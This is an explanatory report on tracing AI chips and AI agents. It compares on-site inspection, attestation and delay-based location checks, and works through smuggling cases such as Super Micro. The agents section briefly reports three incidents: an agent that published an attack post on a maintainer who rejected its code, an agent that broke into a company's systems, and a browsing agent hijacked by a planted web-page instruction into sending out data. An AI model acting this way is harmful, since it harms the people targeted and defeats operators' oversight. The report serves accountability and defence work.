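# Tracing AI Agents and Chips: Identification on Inspection Compared with Continuous Reporting

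## Two ways of tracing chips and agents

Tracing an AI chip or an AI agent means establishing which one it is, where it is, and who is responsible for it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor, usually a data-centre GPU, that companies use to train or run AI models. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for an operator, such as browsing, sending messages or running code. An operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent or runs a set of chips.

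Governments want to trace AI chips mainly because the United States restricts their export. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it "indisputable" that chips reach China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many. The demand for tracing agents comes from the people they affect, who can see what an agent does to them but not whose agent it is.

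In identification on inspection, a chip or agent carries an identifier that is used only when someone encounters the chip or agent and checks it. In continuous reporting, the chip or agent sends messages to a remote party on a schedule, so a missing message is also informative. Many schemes combine elements of both. The choice between them is different for GPUs, which are physical objects, than for agents, which are programs their owners can copy in a second.

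### A relabelled chip and an anonymous agent

In October 2025, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia GPUs. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them using falsified paperwork. Prosecutors have also charged a second man, alleging that workers in US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the goods for export as generic computer parts.

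If a customs officer opened one of those crates, the label would match the papers, but both would be false. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that modern AI chips also hold a unique cryptographic key. Relabeling a chip doesn't change its key. An officer with the right equipment could power the chip up, have it prove its identity and look up the sale. That would lead to the first buyer, who prosecutors say was a straw purchaser. The other approach is to wait for the chip to report. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so the first sign of diversion would come when it connected from the wrong country or failed to connect from where it was supposed to be.

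In the agent's case, from February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh worked out from the account's public activity that it had run for 59 hours at regular intervals, day and night, and had published the attack eight hours in. That is decent evidence that software was acting by itself, but it doesn't identify anyone. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, calls the agent "untraceable".

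The operator eventually came forward anonymously. A follow-up post on The Shamblog reports that the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing, and had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

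A signed identifier on the account would have let GitHub or Shambaugh find out whose agent this was as soon as they encountered it. With regular reports, a monitoring service would also have known, but Shambaugh would have found out only if the service shared the information. Neither the identifier nor the reports existed, and the records that did exist were probably held by the model vendors, the companies that host the models an agent calls and log those calls by account.

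*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this split as the general difficulty. The victim sees the agent's actions and the vendor holds the account, but nothing connects the two. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations. The attack was attributed only when the two investigations were connected. The paper accepts that investigators can solve such cases one at a time, using platform records, financial trails and legal process, but warns that agents may produce incidents faster than anyone can work through them.

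### Who starts, how often, and what silence means

Three questions separate the two methods.

| | Identification on inspection | Continuous reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange? | The person or system doing the checking | Usually the chip or agent, or software running beside it |
| How often does it happen? | When the two meet, which may be never | At a fixed interval |
| What does silence mean? | Nothing, unless someone has asked | Something is wrong, or the connection is |

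Of the three questions, the one about who starts is the least reliable. In delay-based location verification, the time a chip takes to return a signed answer limits how far it can be from a trusted "landmark server", and accounts differ on who begins. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald describes the server sending the signal. Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, in which the exporter or end user initiates the check after a request from BIS. The chip's answer is the same either way, and it counts as a report because somebody expects it by a certain time.

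The methods lie on a range. Having a GPU sign a random number once, on the day it reaches a data centre, is an inspection. If the checker repeats this every day, keeps the answers and follows up when one is missing, the same signature from the same key becomes a form of continuous reporting. The interval between checks sets how long a loss can go unnoticed. If a chip leaves at a random moment and checks happen every $T$ days, it will have been gone for an average of $T/2$ days at the next check, which is about six months with a yearly visit and twelve hours with a daily message. This assumes that the check works and that someone acts on the first failure. Shortening $T$ costs money and usually reveals more about whoever runs the chip.

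Some schemes fall between inspection and continuous reporting. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, under which an owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office. This is an inspection, but failing to respond counts against the owner. Data centres with a special US export authorisation must submit reports twice a year, which leaves enough time between reports to hide a good deal. Authorities can also attach a reporting device to cargo that has no built-in way to report. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters story that US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines.

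### Keys, signatures and registries

Both methods rest on the same few cryptographic tools, plus one that is just record-keeping.

A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. For example, a GPU's private key stays in its hardware, and an auditor needs only the public key to check the GPU.

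A signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key signed exactly that message. If an agent signs an order for two tickets and someone changes it to twenty in transit, the check fails.

Someone checking a public key needs to know whose key it is. They can find out from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a party they already trust, that the key belongs to a particular device, person or company. Nvidia's GPUs have identity certificates, and the company runs an online service, described in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, that verifiers can use to check whether a certificate is still valid.

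A signature alone is open to replay, because someone could record a chip's valid answer on Monday and send the recording on Tuesday, after the chip is gone. In a challenge and response, the verifier therefore sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, which the chip or agent must include in what it signs. Monday's recording would contain the old nonce and fail Tuesday's check. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, describes the nonce as a way for the verifier to tell that the evidence belongs to the current exchange.

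Shambaugh used a simple variant of this idea. He asked anyone claiming to own crabby-rathbun to send him a unique key in a message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. In a proper challenge the verifier would choose the key, but here the claimant chose it. The order of events still gave similar evidence, because only someone who controlled an account could make the key appear there afterwards.

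Attestation puts these pieces together. It is a signed statement from a device, made with its built-in key, of which device it is and what firmware it runs. A developer on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence for a recent GPU:

1. The verifier generates a nonce and asks the GPU's driver for a report.
2. The driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements of the software in use.
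3. The verifier fetches the GPU's certificate and checks that it is genuine and still valid.
4. The verifier checks the report's signature against the certificate, and then checks the measurements of the driver and the start-up firmware.

The party that checks the evidence need not be the party that acts on it, though each extra party is one more that somebody has to trust. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the standard description of remote attestation. It grew out of drafts such as the IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021), which separates the attester that produces evidence, the verifier that appraises it and the relying party that makes a decision. With exported chips, the GPU would be the attester, a server run by the manufacturer might be the verifier, and BIS would be the relying party.

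Attestation doesn't show where a chip is, who owns it or what they use it for. Location has to come from a visit or from timing. Ownership has to come from a registry, which records who each identifier belongs to and where the chip or agent should be. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of cars, where a licence plate leads to a driver because a registry links the two. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald say inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which ones should be. CSET wants a single entity to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip has changed hands several times. The registry is probably the weakest part of any scheme because, unlike a signature check, which gives a definite yes or no, it relies on the last seller being willing to report the sale.

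### The failures a scheme has to face

The main worry with chips is diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or owner that its export licence does not allow. Diversion can happen before or after installation, and there are two other ways to evade the controls.

- Diversion in transit. Someone redirects the shipment before the chip reaches its declared destination, as prosecutors allege in the relabelling case. Nobody has yet powered the chip on, so it can't answer a challenge over a network.
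- Diversion after installation. The chip arrives, passes whatever check awaits it, and later moves or changes hands. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia. A resale need not break any rule, but from that day a registry that still lists the first buyer is wrong.
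- Substitution by dummies. The owner shows inspectors something that looks like the chip, as in the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro smuggling case, in which a contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).
- Lawful chips rented to barred users. The chip stays exactly where its licence says, and a customer who could not have bought it uses it over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in the summer of 2026, still treat regulation of cloud access under the main US export rules as a future possibility.

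Tracing fails differently for agents, partly because it is less clear what counts as "the agent". A GPU is one physical object with one key inside it. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent instance" for a model and its supporting software set up for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. They compare it to a running process on a computer. Two instances of the same agent can serve different people and behave differently. If an agent's key is an ordinary file, any copy of the software can include it.

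- No identifier. The agent carries nothing that leads to its operator, as with crabby-rathbun.
- A stolen key. Someone other than the operator signs with the operator's key, and every signature checks out.
- A hijacked agent with a valid key. The right agent holds the right key but is following someone else's orders. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a browsing agent that meets a planted instruction on a web page and starts sending data out. The identifier leads to the operator, who may have had no idea.
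- A crash or a hang. A crashed agent has stopped. A hung one is still running, at least as far as the computer's list of processes goes, but it is getting nowhere. Nobody need have done anything wrong, and it still matters if the agent was halfway through a payment or was supposed to be watching something.
- An unregistered copy. Someone starts a further instance that the registry does not list. It may be the operator, in a hurry, or a thief. Shambaugh's complaint that an agent "can be endlessly duplicated" has no counterpart among chips, since nobody can copy a GPU by copying a folder.

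### Four criteria

CSET judged ways of locating chips by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods they consider by maturity, effectiveness and required access. Both lists suit export enforcement, but a comparison that also covers agents needs broader criteria. The four used here are tamper resistance, cost and power, privacy, and the failures each method catches.

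Tamper resistance is the effort needed to get a false answer accepted. Faking a serial-number sticker takes very little effort. Extracting a private key from a chip should take much more, though a cheat may instead interfere with the network that carries the answer. A scheme does not need to be perfectly tamper-resistant because, as Avellar and Grunewald argue, a check is useful if it makes evasion difficult enough.

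Cost and power both limit what can run all the time. Inspections take staff time and travel, while continuous reporting needs servers, software and someone to read the alarms. Power isn't a problem for a GPU in a rack, but it is the main constraint for a tracker in a shipping crate because the battery has to outlast the journey.

Privacy depends on what the checker learns beyond the answer to the question, and who else can see it. Someone who reads an identifier on contact learns about one encounter, whereas a stream of telemetry (measurements such as temperature, load or an agent's tool use) can reveal when a company is busy and perhaps what it is doing. Chan and colleagues stress that linking an agent to a legal identity does not require publishing that identity, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only to authorised parties.

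"Failures caught" covers which of the nine failures a method reveals, how soon, and how often it raises false alarms. False alarms deserve as much attention as misses. A GPU that stops reporting may be on its way to another country, or a technician may have unplugged it to replace a fan, and the landmark server receives no signal in either case.

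## Checking chips by inspection

Inspectors compare a list of the chips that should be at a site with the chips that are there. Most of the difficulty is in getting a reliable list and making sure the chips at the site are genuine.

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection procedure that BIS could carry out itself or delegate to accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. The inspector first reviews documents, then visits the site, takes photographs and writes a report. They mention attestation of a powered-on chip only in a footnote, as a stronger but slower check. The history of chip smuggling suggests that attestation should be a separate step.

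### From the record to the report

Before the visit, the company hands over its export licence, a statement of what the chips are for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and delivery logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors need a second source to check these papers against, because a company that has resold chips can leave them off its list.

BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show total shipments over time rather than what a site holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres with the special export authorisation must keep them, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty. But even a rough record can give inspectors grounds to investigate before they read any serial numbers, for example if a customer has bought more chips than its building could hold.

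On arrival, the inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them against the names they received. They count the chips, draw a random sample of serial numbers and look for the matching chips. They should also examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A server's label identifies only the server, so the registry has to record which GPUs are inside it. Otherwise, somebody could remove the GPUs and leave a server that still matches the registry.

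The inspector next connects a laptop to a running server, has a GPU attest to its identity with a signed answer, and looks that identity up in the registry. It is safest to disconnect the server from every other machine first, because a genuine GPU in another country could otherwise supply the answer over the network. In a working data centre, disconnecting the server means interrupting a job. In a warehouse, someone has to unpack the server and find enough power to start it.

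Finally, the inspectors photograph the equipment with time and location stamps, save screenshots of the inventory system and write a report. The report lists the number of chips they checked, the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the owner's explanations, and BIS can use it to plan the next visit. For chips that returned a signed answer, the report should include the nonce and the answer. Anyone with the certificate can then repeat the check years later, which gives stronger evidence of a chip's identity than a photograph of a sticker.

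### Why a printed serial number is weaker

The inspector compares the printed serial number with a list, so a copied number matches as well as the original. Smugglers can easily find the right numbers to copy because they have handled the real machines.

To fake the identity of a GPU that has a private key, a cheat would need to extract the key from the chip, which is far harder than printing a label, or have the genuine chip respond from somewhere else.

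Inspectors can also read a serial number from the server's management software. This is somewhat more reliable than reading it from a sticker, because a cardboard replica has no software, but the owner controls the software and can alter what it displays. Screenshots of a dashboard have the same weakness.

Reading serial numbers is still worthwhile because it takes seconds. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen and attestation as confirmation. This works only if inspectors choose the chips for attestation at random, whether or not the labels look right. If they test only chips with suspicious labels, they will miss the ones with well-forged labels.

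### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server manufacturer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

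In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. According to the department, the manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

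The size of the orders attracted attention inside Super Micro. According to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, and Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

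Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already gone to China by then, and that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work.

The Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, arranged its own inspection for December. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the dummies. They then repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. During the inspection, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the indictment. AsiaOne adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer about the servers.

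Accounts differ on how well this worked. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection. Super Micro's chief executive, Liang (2026), wrote in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that the schemes deceived both the federal authorities and the company's compliance team.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a court will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Supermicro (2026), though the company dismissed some staff for breaking its policies.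 Gerut points out that the company gave few details of the investigators' findings.

Attestation would have exposed the dummies, because a replica without a working GPU has no key to sign a nonce with. Pressing the power button would have been enough for these dummies, but a more careful smuggler could put a cheap working computer inside the case, and attestation would expose that too.

The other steps would have helped less. The stickers were meant to defeat a serial-number check. Checking credentials might have exposed the person from the "law firm", which would have been a good reason to look harder, but it would not have shown where the servers were. The document review would have been more likely to work. A company with real customers has little reason to leave billions of dollars' worth of servers in boxes while newer models come out, and a visit to the data centres named in the leases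 could have shown whether Company-1 had anywhere to install them.

### Visits, cameras, walkthroughs and returns

Avellar and Grunewald compare on-site inspection with three alternatives that need less travel.

| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | Inspectors go to the chips and look at them | Established | High | Invasive |
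| Fixed cameras | Auditors watch the site through installed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them to | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | The owner ships a named chip to a US office | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

A high rating means the method is difficult to evade for state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind intermediaries and brokers set up to resell chips. A medium rating means a sophisticated actor could evade the method. The authors rated the methods by judgement and did not test them.

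The high rating for on-site visits seems generous. The paper's summary describes such a visit as "visually checking which chips are there", and the Super Micro dummies were allegedly built to pass a visual check. Brokers, one of the three kinds of adversary, had a large part in staging them. The rating is too high for a visit that relies on stickers, though it is probably right for one that includes signed answers.

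Fixed cameras come close to continuous reporting because an auditor can look in at any time. Each camera should have its own key and certificate to show which device recorded the footage, and each should be in view of another camera that would record anyone covering it. The paper's main concern is that an AI-generated video could replace the real feed. It suggests encrypted streams under the auditor's control, unscripted requests to staff and possibly laser scanners, which are used in nuclear inspections, to detect movement around the racks. Suitable equipment may be hard to buy. The paper identifies one commercial camera with the necessary certificates, but it could not be confirmed that the camera stamps footage with the time and place. Even a genuine picture of a rack does not show whether the GPUs are still inside the servers.

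In a directed walkthrough, the auditor decides where the camera goes and can ask staff to open a particular server or hold up a code, which works like a nonce. The auditor could also have a GPU sign a real nonce during the call. The signature would prove that a genuine GPU had answered, but only the video would link that GPU to the machine on screen, and the owner could have wired that machine to a GPU elsewhere. This is a good reason to keep the medium rating.

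Random return requests make owners responsible for getting their chips inspected. BIS or an auditor draws serial numbers from a central registry and tells the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. The owner has to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere it shouldn't be. Staff check the chip and send it back. If a chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or never arrives, an investigation follows. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

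The owner can't mislead inspectors with a staged warehouse under this method, because the owner has to hand over the chip and the inspectors can examine it on their own premises. They need to do more than read the label, because, according to the paper, an owner could move a serial number to a different chip or send a replica. A signed answer from the chip would establish its identity, but many data-centre GPUs are modules that work only in a matching server, so the inspectors' office would need that server too.

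A smuggler with a cooperative buyer might still meet the deadline for one chip, since a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours and the smuggler could then post the chip locally. The courier's records would show where the parcel was sent from, but not where the chip had been the day before. Removing dozens of chips from working servers and bringing them back through customs at once would be much harder. The high rating therefore depends on asking for enough chips in the same round.

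Owners may object to pulling working GPUs out of their servers. Avellar and Grunewald reply that data centres already replace faulty ones. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. They think returns would add only a small fraction to this work, and that BIS could lend spare chips in the meantime. Their claim about the added work depends on how many chips an inspector has to request.

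### How many chips to check

Suppose a share $f$ of the chips on a list is missing. A chip drawn at random from the list is present with probability $1-f$. If an inspector draws $n$ chips, the probability that all of them are present is about $(1-f)^n$, and in that case the inspector notices nothing wrong. The probability of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

$$P \approx 1-(1-f)^n.$$

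To be 95% sure of finding one, set $P = 0.95$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}.$$

The approximation works for small $f$, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-f)$ is close to $-f$.

| Share missing | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

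So about 60 checks are enough if 5% of the chips are missing, and about 300 if 1% are. These figures are slightly too high for small sites, because an inspector doesn't draw the same chip twice. If 10 of 1,000 chips are missing, for example, 258 checks give 95% confidence.

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the fleet. Three hundred checks will probably reveal a 1% loss whether the list has 10,000 chips or 100,000. But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 chips, which is a lot of computing power to lose. To detect 100 missing chips in a fleet of that size, or 0.1%, an inspector needs about 3,000 checks.

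Small samples become more useful when inspectors repeat them. Checking 60 chips has a 45% chance of revealing that 1% are missing, but four independent rounds of 60 have a 91% chance if the chips stay missing throughout.

The formula rests on several assumptions, and a smuggler can attack any of them. One is that the registry is complete. An unregistered chip can't be drawn, so $f$ covers only losses among registered chips. Another is that inspectors draw a chip from the registry and then look for it. If they instead pick machines from the racks, every machine they pick will be present, even if others are missing.

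The chips to inspect must be drawn at random, and the owner must not learn early which ones were drawn. An auditor who favors the owner could undermine the check by choosing chips that the owner is known to have. The 60 checks should also be spread over 60 servers. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs, and a smuggler is likely to take the whole server, so checking all eight GPUs in one server provides little more evidence than checking one.

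The owner must also have no time to move chips back before an inspection. With a week's notice, an owner could borrow servers from a customer or bring them over from another site. If the inspectors record signed identities, they will notice a chip that belongs somewhere else, but not one that belongs at the site and was brought back only for the inspection.

The formula also assumes that the inspector can tell when a chip is missing. If a check exposes a fake only with probability $d$, the chance of success falls to about $1-(1-fd)^n$. With 5% of the chips replaced by fakes and a check that exposes half of them, the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. In the Super Micro case, so many chips were allegedly replaced that a handful of working tests would almost certainly have been enough. If the stickers were convincing, though, $d$ was close to zero for a serial-number check, and reading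 every sticker in the warehouse would not have helped. Only checks that could expose a fake should therefore count towards the 60 or the 300.

Whether return requests are bearable depends on the size of the fleet. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, the 1,056 GPUs in the supercomputing study need about five replacements annually. Sixty return requests would be more than twelve times that, so the argument that returns add little to normal work fails for a fleet of this size. For 60 returns to add only a tenth to the normal work, a fleet would need about 130,000 GPUs. BIS could spread 60 requests across a whole country and learn whether a substantial share of the chips there had gone, but it would learn very little about any one owner, so a visit is the better choice for a single small data centre.

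Ordinary replacements can cause false alarms too. If the registry is a year out of date and 0.45% of the GPUs have since left for repair or disposal, a check of 300 has about a 74% chance of including at least one of them. A single missing chip is therefore a reason to ask for the replacement records, and owners should report replacements as they happen.

### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia does its own inspections at customer sites, under the name post-shipment verifications. In a press release of 30 November 2026, it said it would continue them to make sure that products remain where the rules permit. It did not say how many sites it visits, how it selects chips or how often it fails to find one. It also said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use its software for verifying the identity and location of their chips.

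The best-known result concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* relays a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres. US and Singaporean officials have been examining whether Megaspeed passed restricted chips on to China. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion.

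Both statements could be true. The unseen chips may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. But if Nvidia checked only the chips in the data centres it saw, its inspection could not have revealed that any were missing. A better test would be to select a few hundred chips from the import records and ask Megaspeed to produce each one. If the gap was as large as Bloomberg reported and the chips were really gone, even a sample this small would almost certainly have included some of the missing chips.

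Nvidia appears to have become stricter. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that, after pressure from Washington, the company sent out field inspectors, telephoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine and cut its list of approved buyers. The cuts suggest that the checks turned up customers Nvidia did not want to keep, but not that it found chips missing.

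Nvidia has also cited a second smuggling case involving Super Micro servers as evidence that its controls work. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the company says that the would-be smugglers failed its due diligence and got no GPUs from it. This claim is about screening buyers before a sale and doesn't show how well Nvidia can find chips after delivery. The indictment also concerned servers that buyers could try to obtain from other sellers. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), however, reports that US officials have highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence.

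Some owners may now count their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that one firm under scrutiny has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. To convince others, the firm would need to let an outsider choose chips from the import records and collect a signed response from each.

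## Having chips report where they are

An inspection shows where a chip is on one day. A chip running in a data centre can also respond to messages over the network, and its response time limits how far it can be from the sender. Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based, relies on this limit. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, times the signed reply and works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

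The technique predates concerns about AI chips. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, most versions come from research on cloud storage, where a provider might save money by moving customers' data abroad in breach of its contracts. Abdou and van Oorschot (2019) summarised two related methods, one for internet users and one for servers, for cases where someone has a reason to fake a location.

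### From the challenge to the registry

An unsigned document with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, turns the idea into a procedure. If the chip signs every answer, the procedure works like this:

1. The chip's server connects to a landmark server, whose location is known, and the two sides check each other's certificates. The clock hasn't started yet.
2. The landmark sends a nonce and starts timing.
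3. The server's CPU passes the nonce to the GPU, which signs it. Most AI accelerators can't run the network protocol themselves, so the CPU relays the messages, but it must have no access to the GPU's key.
4. The landmark stops timing when the answer arrives, and checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time. Other landmarks do the same.
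6. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map. The chip must be inside all of the circles.
7. The verifier compares the area where the circles overlap with the chip's location in the registry.

The signature matters because the server's CPU could reply to a bare ping without involving the GPU. The timing would then show where the server was, even if the GPU had been removed.

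A verifier needs only the circles and a map to confirm that a chip is outside China, but also needs the registry to confirm that the chip is where its owner said it would be. IAPS considers it much easier to rule out restricted countries than to pinpoint a chip, and thinks a few dozen landmarks around the world would probably be enough.

### Turning time into distance

Suppose a chip is $d$ kilometres from the landmark in a straight line and the round trip takes $t$ milliseconds. If no signal travels faster than $v$ kilometres per millisecond, then the challenge and the answer, which together cover at least $2d$, can't have covered more than $vt$. So $2d \le vt$, and

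$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}.$$

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of 150 km in a vacuum or 100 km in fibre. IAPS gives 200 km per millisecond for fibre because it counts only the one-way time.

Owners cannot cheat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit based on its speed in fibre is tighter, but it assumes that the owner has no faster connection, such as a radio or laser link. Using the vacuum limit everywhere would be safer, but many properly located chips would then fail. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS estimated that the vacuum limit might fail to clear a properly located chip more than half the time.

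The measured time also includes more than the signal's journey. If $L$ is the average length of the route in each direction, $s$ is the time the GPU takes to sign and $q$ is any time spent waiting in the network or the server, then for a signal in fibre

$$t = \frac{2L}{v} + s + q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{vt}{2} = L + \frac{v(s+q)}{2}.$$

The route is at least as long as the straight line, and neither $s$ nor $q$ can be negative. The calculated limit is therefore never smaller than the true distance, but it can be much larger. A GPU that took 20 ms to sign would add 2,000 km to the fibre limit.

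The verifier can subtract the signing time, but only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracts 20 ms and the chip can sign in 15 ms, the distance limit comes out 500 km too small, and a distant chip may look near. Signing time therefore has to be short, or at least very steady.

This is a problem for the method proposed in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which identifies a chip by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs. Before a sale, someone runs a special program on each GPU with many random starting values and records the results. Later, the landmark sends one of those values as a challenge and compares the chip's result with the record. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%.

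But each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation in running time would be 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel list a consistent running time as a requirement, but their experiments tested identification, not location.

### A five-millisecond answer in Malaysia

Grunewald's example in Transformer is a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the signed answer after 5 ms. The chip is then within 500 km if the signal travelled through fibre, and within 750 km however it travelled.

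Hainan, the closest part of China apart from some small disputed islands, is almost 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in China. It might not be in Malaysia either, because Singapore is only about 300 km away, and parts of Indonesia and Thailand are also within 500 km.

| Time for the answer | Limit in fibre | Limit in a vacuum | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
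| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the owner has no link faster than fibre |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

A second landmark narrows the area. If a landmark in Singapore receives an answer from the same chip in 1 ms, the chip is at most 150 km away and can't be in Kuala Lumpur. If the registry lists a Kuala Lumpur address, either the chip has moved or the registry is wrong. The chip could still be in Malaysia, across the narrow strait from Singapore.

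The acceptable time also depends on where the chip should be. Kuching, in Malaysian Borneo, is almost 1,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need about 10 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre. A 5 ms cut-off for the whole country would flag every chip in Kuching as suspicious.

### Why a slow answer can't make a chip look near

An owner can easily delay an answer, for example by sending it along a roundabout route. This increases $t$ and makes the circle larger. A chip on Hainan needs at least 12 ms to answer Kuala Lumpur, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. Its owner can increase that time to 50 ms but can't reduce it to 5 ms. To make the chip look near, the owner would have to use a faster link than the verifier assumed, get the chip's key to a machine near the landmark, or tamper with the landmark.

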